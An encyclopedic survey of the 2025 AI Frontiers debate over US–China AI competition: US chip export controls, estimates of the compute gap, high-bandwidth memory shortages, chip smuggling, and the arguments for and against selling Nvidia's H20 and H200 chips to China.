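# The debate in AI Frontiers over US–China AI competition and chip export controls, 2025

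## The publication, its essays and the chip rules they argued about

AI Frontiers is an online publication of expert commentary on the effects of artificial intelligence. It launched on April 7, 2025, with a note inviting "scholars, practitioners, and the public" to write for it (AI Frontiers, 2025), and was still publishing new articles in November 2026. Much of its first year's commentary was about competition between the United States and China. Contributors argued over how far the US leads China in computing power for AI, whether the US should sell China advanced chips, and whether treating AI as a race makes the technology less safe.

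The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, supports AI Frontiers. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is also the publication's editor-in-chief, according to its staff list, and has written for it. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote an essay about deterrence with him, is its head of publications. Laura Hiscott, who wrote its main essay against exporting chips, is a core contributor. Jason Hausenloy, then a staff writer, wrote an earlier essay against chip sales. Corin Katzke, who co-wrote one of the launch essays, also helps write the Center's newsletter.

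These ties matter when counting how many people hold each view, because in-house writers wrote both essays that oppose chip sales outright. The editors also published their critics, such as Jason Ross Arnold, whose case against Hendrycks's deterrence plan ran in August 2025, more than a month before Hendrycks and Khoja defended the plan in AI Frontiers.

### The essays

The table lists the essays on US–China competition that AI Frontiers published between April 2025 and February 2026. In it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most tasks as well as a human expert, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

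| Author | Date | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman | April 2025 | A race to ASI would endanger the US, because nobody could be sure of controlling the winner's system |
| Jason Hausenloy | April 15, 2025 | Selling China the H20 chip helps it run AI on a massive scale |
| Miles Brundage and Grace Werner | April 23, 2025 | The US can compete with China and still work with it against catastrophic risks |
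| Philip Tschirhart and Nick Stockton | April 30, 2025 | Guarding AGI against theft would take a level of security never seen before |
| Scott J Mulligan | May 19, 2025 | Smugglers move tens of thousands of chips a year; signal delays could show where a chip is |
| Nora Ammann and Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse | June 16, 2025 | Mechanisms built into chips could let rivals verify an agreement on AI |
| Michael C. Horowitz and Lauren A. Kahn | June 30, 2025 | Nuclear non-proliferation is a poor model for governing AI |
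| Chris Miller | July 8, 2025 | Controls on tools slowed Chinese chipmaking; controls on chips did not stop competitive Chinese models |
| Anton Leicht | July 23, 2025 | Other countries' room for neutrality depends on what the US and China decide "winning" means |
| Jason Ross Arnold | August 14, 2025 | Deterrence over ASI fails if states cannot see how far their rivals have got |
| Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya | August 28, 2025 | Unreleased models inside US labs are the country's greatest advantage and a neglected weakness |
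| Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja | September 22, 2025 | The threat of sabotage can deter states from a dash for ASI |
| Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest | October 14, 2025 | China's new AI safety body has eminent members and few resources |
| Laura Hiscott | December 16, 2025 | Exporting advanced chips serves Nvidia at the expense of the US |
| Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula | February 2, 2026 | Gaps in the controls on memory chips help China build its own AI chips |
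| Poe Zhao | February 12, 2026 | US firms compete with abundant capital, Chinese firms with efficiency and targeted deployment |

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, another AI Frontiers essay, discusses the terms for selling the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than the H20. It treats the number of chips sold as no less important than the quality of each.

### Why AI needs chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, a program builds the model by repeatedly predicting the next word in a vast body of text and adjusting the parameters after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip, or GPU, does thousands of those multiplications at once. Nvidia, a US company, designs most such chips. Huawei's Ascend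 line is the main Chinese alternative.

People in the field measure computing power, which they call compute, by the number of chips, weighted by how powerful each one is. The compute ratio, total US compute divided by total Chinese compute, is the central figure in the dispute over the American lead. Compute became a government concern because of scaling laws, the observation that larger training runs yield more capable models. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Chris Miller attributes the shift in US policy to officials who had noticed this pattern. If it held, a country without the best chips would struggle to build advanced AI or run it at scale.

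Speed at arithmetic is only half of what a chip needs. During inference the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, and it sits idle while it waits. Suppose a model takes up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4 terabytes a second. The chip can then read through the whole model 40 times a second, so a lone user gets at most about 40 word-pieces a second, however fast the processor is. (Serving many users together spreads the cost of each read, which is why companies do it.)

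High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is designed to ease this bottleneck. Manufacturers stack several layers of memory, connect them with tiny vertical wires, and place the stack right beside the processor. In AI Frontiers, Grunewald and Akula estimate that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

### The rules, from 2018 to January 2026

US export controls forbid or require a license for sales of listed goods to certain countries or buyers. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the controls restrict both China's imports of advanced AI chips and its purchases of the equipment to make such chips domestically.

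The first big restriction was on chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV lithography tools, which print the finest chip patterns. Starting in 2018, the US government pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV tool to a Chinese chipmaker, and the Dutch government withheld the export license. Chinese factories have had to use older machines ever since.

In October 2022 the United States introduced export rules covering chipmaking tools and, for the first time, AI chips as a class. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the rules barred any chip equal to or better than Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, and were meant to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI at scale. Japan and the Netherlands, home to other leading toolmakers, introduced their own controls the next year.

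Until October 2023, the chip rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling nearly the same product to China. That month the Commerce Department dropped the test of link speed and judged chips by their processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power than its best chips but keeps fast memory. This made it poor for training and good for inference, and much of the later argument about the H20 is about how much inference matters.

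Next, in December 2024, the US restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China to slow the production of Chinese AI chips, which need it as much as Nvidia's do. Grunewald and Akula report that in the month before the rule took effect, Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million HBM chips from Samsung, probably worth more than $1 billion.

The Biden administration's last major step, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China remained barred from buying them. The rule never took full effect, and on May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

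By then the new administration had already changed course once on the H20. Early in April 2025 it seemed ready to block sales of the chip, then reportedly shelved the plan after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Hausenloy wrote his essay to protest that decision. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher recounts how the administration halted the sales after all later that month, then told Nvidia three months later that they could resume.

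The White House justified the looser policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for exporting the whole American "AI stack", the layers of the industry from chips and data centers to models and applications, so that other countries would not build on a rival's. In an essay published the same day, Leicht warned against mistaking the plan for a clear strategy, because factions in Washington were still fighting over the matter "from decision to decision."

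In December 2025 the administration made its largest decision so far, clearing the H200 for sale to approved buyers in China, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to carry this out. It reviews applications case by case and caps sales to China at half of Nvidia's H200 sales in the US. The cap still allows large sales. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' essay on how to sell them, and Nvidia could fill those orders once American customers had bought 4 million.

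### The position at the end of 2026

On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

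A shortage of American licenses does not explain this. Li (2026) noted in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licenses at the time. Kessler had even pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Much of the delay seems to have come from Beijing, which had been blocking imports. In August it began granting import licenses for H200s case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. In practice they would go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's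 Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A Chinese firm therefore needs permission from both governments, and may still be unable to power most of the chips it buys.

There is now a separate dispute over who gets the American licenses. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had cleared Chinese firms with empty offices and links to blacklisted companies. One was New Matrix, a Beijing firm with ties to the blacklisted Wise Road, according to the summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Its license lets it assemble servers that use the H200.

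The main statute behind the chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress gave the executive branch broad power to decide which goods need a license. The Commerce Department made the chip rules under that power, so the H20 could go from banned to permitted in three months without a vote in Congress. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later. Mulligan writes in AI Frontiers that the act would require export-controlled chips to have some means of verifying their location.

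## How large the US lead in computing power is and whether it will last

In July 2025, Chris Miller concluded in AI Frontiers that export controls had badly slowed China's chipmaking and kept Chinese hardware out of foreign data centers, but had done little to hold back China's AI models.

### Miller's three tests

Miller judges the controls' effect on chipmaking by imagining what would have happened without them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV lithography tool in 2019. Miller thinks it would then have bought many more, with government support, and overtaken Samsung and Intel to become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind Taiwan's TSMC. Western firms would probably have invested less, for fear that SMIC would drive down their profits.

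Owning extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines does not guarantee success in making AI chips. Intel has them, as TSMC does, but makes far fewer AI chips. There is clearer evidence that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC struggles without them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that less than half of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

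By Miller's figures, China was still a marginal producer of AI chips in 2025. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. China legally imported about 1 million Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei's largest supplier was the Taiwanese company TSMC, from which a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei until 2024. Blablová and Rahman more precisely describe these as logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies, so 2 million dies are enough for at most 1 million such chips.

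Miller found no serious slowing in China's development of AI models. Alibaba and DeepSeek had built models that scored about as well as American ones on standard tests, though DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." The chip shortage may have hurt China more in running models than in building them. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in early 2025, presumably for lack of chips. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned telecoms firms had bought many of them and ran their data centers badly.

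Later measurements support Miller's claim about released models. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. The gap looks larger when measured in time. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney cite experts who estimated in 2025 that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind. Both figures probably understate the American lead because they exclude models that US companies have not released. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China in April, cited Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking cybersecurity skills that outsiders could not try.

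Miller found only one announced overseas deal for Huawei's AI chips, 3,000 Ascends for Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement. Huawei still has few chips to spare for export. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the company admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough to meet demand.

### Why estimates of the lead differ

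Miller's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips looks far too low. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected that Huawei would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder. TrendForce (2025) cites a similar number from the *Wall Street Journal*.

The two camps seem to have counted different things when estimating Huawei's AI chip output for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that China could produce at most 200,000 chips, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. SemiAnalysis counted everything Huawei could ship, including chips built around a stockpile of 2.9 million TSMC dies, and wrote that Huawei's numbers would be much lower without this "die bank." In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and data behind AI, estimated 2025 output at 800,000. Epoch's estimate is the better guide to how many chips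 Chinese customers got, while the official figure is closer to what China could have made alone.

Estimates of the overall national lead vary even more. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the US has about three times as many AI chips as China. But a chip count doesn't reflect how powerful each chip is. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second, about six times the 376 trillion of Huawei's Ascend 910B.

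Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 model. By this measure, China has only about 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it has about 18% of the chips, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on Epoch's October data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of computing power at 72%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also measures performance, but only for supercomputers that its researchers could identify.

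| Source | What it compares | US side | Chinese side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% of world total | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Computing power produced in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | 23 million H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 26 to 1 |

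The last two rows differ because one covers all the computing power each country has accumulated and the other covers a single year's production by two companies. Much of China's stock consists of Nvidia chips that its firms bought legally or smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up roughly a third of Chinese computing power. Leaving them out would raise a US lead of 7 to 1 to more than 10 to 1, so a ratio near 10 to 1 does not necessarily contradict a lower one.

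The US lead in computing power, 7 to 1, is the most useful figure for comparing how much AI each country can build and run, and the lead is growing. 何 reports that the US took 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's chips come with better software, which lets users get more out of them, so the practical gap is probably wider than 7 to 1.

### The memory bottleneck

Huawei's main problem is now memory, for reasons Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula set out in *High-Bandwidth Memory* (AI Frontiers, February 2026). Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately, and chipmakers join it to the processor late in assembly. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so Huawei cannot finish the chip without them, however many logic dies it has. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US control 97% of HBM production. CXMT, China's leading memory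 maker, was still making a generation of HBM that South Korean firms first produced in 2016.

Huawei has relied on a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory. Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks before the last-minute purchase of 7 million Samsung stacks. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the combined 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips, or two years of Huawei's output at the 2025 rate. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

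It is unclear how much of the gap Chinese factories can fill. Grunewald and Akula guessed that they would produce enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100, but stressed how uncertain this was. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei's supply from Chinese makers was enough for only 240,000 Ascends. The lower figure looks more accurate, because no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November, according to Downing (2026) in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

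The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has already changed what Huawei builds. Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but half will be the 950PR, a version that apparently uses slower, more plentiful memory. The 950PR suits the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's request. Writing the answer depends more on fast memory, and Huawei is saving its HBM for the 950DT, a version that can handle that stage well.

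Grunewald and Akula argue that the US let much of this memory through by announcing its plans too early. Officials had hinted at HBM controls for nine months and then gave another month's notice. They write that future rules should come with almost no warning, even if some allies have not yet agreed. This advice comes too late to prevent the HBM stockpile, but it could matter for the next round of controls on tools.

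The rules on chipmaking tools still have gaps. Dutch and Japanese firms can sell China older lithography machines, and Chinese factories can use them to make finer patterns by printing each layer in several passes, though this is slower and causes more defects. The rules also omit equipment for hybrid bonding, a way of joining layers of silicon directly that future HBM will probably need. The US left CXMT off its main trade blacklist after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that earns 45% of its revenue in China. Grunewald and Akula want the US to blacklist CXMT, restrict bonding tools and press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China.

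Some evidence supports their concern about bonding. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding equipment, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. Tighter controls are politically difficult, however. The US government considered blacklisting CXMT in 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea for diplomatic reasons.

Smugglers exploited another gap in the rule, which covered loose HBM but not HBM already attached to a chip. Several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung memory lightly to very simple processors, and buyers in China could then remove it. SemiAnalysis believes this particular trade has stopped. To prevent a repeat, Grunewald and Akula recommend warning manufacturers about suspicious orders, paying whistleblowers, and raising the enforcement agency's budget by 60%, to $303 million.

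### The case that the lead will fade

Miller ended with four uncertainties: how fast China would expand its chip production, whether it could keep smuggling chips on a large scale, whether AI progress would continue to shift from training to inference, and whether the economic gains would come mainly from specialized products or from the most capable models. There are now reasonable estimates of production and smuggling, but the questions about inference and specialized products remain open.

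Those who expect China to catch up can point first to Huawei's plans. The company intends to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations, the second due in 2028, and to make up for weak chips by linking thousands of them into one system. Peddie reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. It also plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030, which would fit more transistors on each chip without EUV tools.

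Epoch AI doubts that this will be enough, because Nvidia is improving too. On paper, Nvidia's B300 is already almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's production in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

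These forecasts assume that China will not have its own EUV tools before 2030. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and hoped for volume manufacturing by 2027. Success would undermine Epoch's forecast, mainly for the years after 2028, because a new tool takes time to produce good chips in quantity.

Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. There have since been signs of progress. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

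CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. It judged that China could already match the largest American training clusters, which then had about 100,000 chips. The largest American clusters have since grown much bigger. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China could pool chips from several sites, but training across them is technically harder.

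Smuggling has helped China but has done little to narrow the US lead. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is less than 3% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone. The range is wide because Epoch AI relied on patchy evidence from cases of diverted shipments and reports of banned chips on sale in China, and some chips probably appear in both. Trade records provide a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

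Chinese firms can also rent chips in other countries. CSIS left this out of its count, and Epoch's national shares are based on where chips are, not who uses them. If the US has 72% of the world's computing power and China 10%, Chinese firms could rent the remaining 18% and the US would still have more than twice as much. This rough limit leaves out chips inside the US, which Chinese firms may also try to use through cloud services. But a cloud company can cut off a customer, while a seller can't take back a chip it has sold.

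More efficient models are a better reason to expect the gap in computing power to matter less. Having far fewer chips has forced Chinese developers to use them efficiently, and they have stayed close to the frontier. But American companies can copy published methods and apply them to many more chips. Efficiency would help China most if, as Miller suggests, the profits lie in specialized products that need less computing power. Sales so far show little sign of this. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue is an imperfect measure of the wider economic benefit, though, because users can run many Chinese models without paying the developer.

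Some of the efficiency also comes from American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, by the America First Policy Institute, which advocates a harder line on China, Anthropic reported that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, points out that distillation saves Chinese companies scarce computing power, because American data centers generate the answers. Distillation helps a follower stay close more than it helps it overtake, since the follower needs a better model to copy.

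Stealing a model outright would be quicker. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Philip Tschirhart and Nick Stockton note that a model's parameters, or weights, fit in files of a few terabytes, which anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy. They use RAND researchers' scale of five security levels, the highest of which is meant to stop state operations with more than a thousand staff. Such an operation could hack the network, recruit employees and tamper with hardware at the same time.

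To prevent the theft of model weights, Tschirhart and Stockton suggest sealed data centers with no outside connection and constant monitoring of staff. Vetting staff would be difficult because, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told them that only the small groups working directly with the weights would need the strictest rules. (AI Frontiers first reported that he said any national AI project would need the highest level of security, and corrected this two weeks later.) Even then, Nevo said, there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and ensure that nobody can extract its weights.

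The US lead in chips offers the least protection against the theft of AI models. Lohn warned that China has a growing motive to steal them, since the best models now give an advantage in cyberattacks and some are not for sale. China would still need many chips to offer a stolen model to millions of users or to train its successor, but a team of government hackers using it to look for software flaws would need far fewer.

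## Whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China

Supporters of chip sales mostly accept that the US leads in computing power. They think the US is more likely to keep that lead by making Chinese companies depend on American chips than by withholding them.

### The case for selling

The White House's AI Action Plan favored exports to keep other countries from relying on a rival's AI. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* that the plan also calls computing power a source of "novel military capabilities" and favors denying it to adversaries. Officials who want to sell chips to China are therefore applying to a rival an argument that the White House first made about other countries.

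Laura Hiscott's *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (AI Frontiers, 2025) replies to the case for exports. It quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who summed up the economic goal as "Winning the AI race = market share." It also quotes David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and worried about Huawei chips and DeepSeek models reaching poorer countries. Sacks wrote that unless American technology was just as easy to buy, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world." Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious interest in the question, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

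The argument about dependence rests on software. Developers who buy Nvidia chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and must rework them to switch to Huawei. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is twelve years younger, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help convert their code. Each customer that stays with Nvidia avoids that work, and Huawei loses the revenue and feedback that would improve its chips.

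Sales to China also help pay for Nvidia's research, though recent sales have been too small to contribute much. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Xinhua reported. An open market could bring in far more. According to Adamson and colleagues, China supplied 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls.

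Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) adds that a shortage of chips makes China invest more in its own. Huawei already sells phones and other devices throughout Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its AI chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there would have a reason to buy their data centers from Huawei too. The commentary recommends selling China chips that are highly capable but not the best.

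A second Brookings commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), argues that the answer depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. If it is a few years away and requires the best chips, a blockade could give the US a lasting advantage. If it is distant, a blockade mainly deprives American companies of customers. The commentary took the second view in February, arguing that progress from larger models had stalled. Later progress has weakened that premise. By April Anthropic had Mythos, which has striking cybersecurity skills, and models have kept improving quickly since. The same reasoning now favors tighter controls.

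In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out a subtler argument without fully endorsing it. The early controls targeted China's ability to build frontier models. The H20 is mainly an inference chip, and Beijing wants to use AI throughout its economy, so banning the chip could look like an attack on Chinese growth in general. China might respond with sabotage, new limits on rare materials or earlier action against Taiwan. If the US is already winning a mostly commercial race, Leicht reasons, it has little to gain from provoking such a response. Selling Nvidia chips to China for a few more years would also delay the close integration of Chinese hardware and software that could eventually make Huawei formidable.

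Leicht himself raises a serious objection. Chinese companies are short of chips, so each H20 they buy frees a comparable Huawei chip for export. Sales to China could therefore help create the foreign competitor that Sacks fears.

### Hiscott's reply

Hiscott's main answer is that buying a chip doesn't commit the buyer to anything else. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had compared AI with 5G, where the US lost customers because it had no package to rival Huawei's. But a country that installs Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip runs any model. After the sale, the American company can't influence which model the customer runs and earns nothing more from the chip.

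This refutes the claim that exporting chips will spread American models, but not the narrower claim about CUDA, because a developer can depend on Nvidia's software while building a Chinese model. The remaining dispute is whether that dependence is worth the help that chip exports give Chinese developers.

Hiscott writes that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 AI models of 2024 on US hardware, to show how much American chips already help them. Her accompanying chart comes from Adamson and colleagues, who cite Blablová and Rahman for a similar statement. Blablová and Rahman studied a different sample, 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. They date the first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, from iFlytek, to January 2024.

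The pattern is clear, but 97% is probably too precise. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, and some Chinese labs that reportedly train on Huawei chips don't mention it in their technical documents. The 97% figure is also out of date. Tech Buzz China notes that DeepSeek optimized its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. That alone does not show which chips trained the model.

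Hiscott also argues that exports take chips from American developers, who already face shortages. The chips China buys need the same memory, factory time and final assembly as those for US customers. Adamson and colleagues estimated the effect of exporting the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With no exports or smuggling, the US would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Selling China 26% of Nvidia's planned output would reduce that ratio to 4.0 if factories could expand to meet the extra orders, and to 3.3 if they couldn't. Competition for supply would therefore reduce the US advantage, but by much less than China's direct gain would.

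Hiscott points out in response to Sacks that Huawei can't meet demand at home and so has few chips to export. Huawei doesn't expect to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. These points address the fear of losing foreign markets soon, but not Brookings' concern about the longer term.

Dean Ball, the main staff author of the executive order on exporting the American AI stack, concedes much of Hiscott's case. Hiscott quotes his warning that the US might help build data centers abroad, even with public money, only for customers to run Chinese or other foreign models in them. Ball proposes that American AI developers, chip companies and data center operators build the facilities together and run American models in them, with government support. OpenAI for Countries, which offers local data centers and adapted versions of ChatGPT, is an early example. Hiscott likes the idea but observes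 that most deals so far have been for hardware alone.

Ball's worry applies even inside the United States. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* says that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The companies chose them because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. If American firms with ready access to American chips choose Chinese models, selling those chips abroad is unlikely to win loyalty to American models. The chairs proposed strengthening American open models, which addresses the problem more directly than selling chips does.

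### What China would do with more chips

Miller found that export controls barely slowed Chinese models. This is a problem for Hiscott, because if Chinese developers did so well without the best chips, it is unclear why selling them more chips would make much difference.

The quality of a country's best model is a poor measure of how much AI the country can use. RAND explains that China can assign enough chips to a few important projects, but its overall shortage limits how many companies work at the frontier, how many models they train at once and how many users they serve. More chips would ease these limits and allow more experiments. Research took most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). The difference in resources is already large. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent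 over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Controls also take years to have their full effect because existing chips remain useful. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the US tightened its rules in 2023. Developers have kept using older generations of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. When Miller judged the controls in mid-2025, Chinese labs were still using those older chips. Large H200 sales would replace them just as they were losing their value.

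The effect of selling advanced chips to China depends heavily on how many the US sells. The January 2026 rule could let China buy 890,000 H200s, according to a CNAS estimate reported on SemiWiki. Those chips would provide about as much processing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. A sale of 100,000 or 200,000 would matter much less, since many would replace chips that Chinese firms would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad, as Phillips-Robins notes.

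Miller's evidence therefore shows that China can build good models with limited hardware, but it gives no reason to think that hundreds of thousands more chips would be useless.

### Beijing's reluctance to buy

Since 2025, the Chinese government has done more than Washington to keep the H200 out of China. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) suggests that Chinese officials would accept weaker AI models for now in exchange for a strong chip industry later. They did something similar with payment cards, keeping Visa and Mastercard out of the domestic market while China UnionPay improved. They also learned from the H20 that Washington might withdraw permission for a chip after Chinese companies come to rely on it.

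Chinese companies were keener. In July 2026 the government told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they explained why they needed them, according to the Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts saw this as a temporary measure to ease a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026). Reuters reports that by November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 waited in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China and did not say whether it would resume.

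This badly weakens the argument that sales create dependence. Individual companies might well stay with Nvidia if they could, but Beijing can use American chips to fill gaps while reserving enough demand for Huawei to keep it growing. Leicht's best guess was that China was making a mistake by buying Nvidia chips, and that supporters of exports would gladly let it do so. By 2026, however, Beijing had largely stopped the purchases.

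Beijing's policy also makes modest sales less dangerous, because China won't take every chip it is offered. But if Chinese officials decided they needed computing power urgently, they could approve the waiting chips at once.

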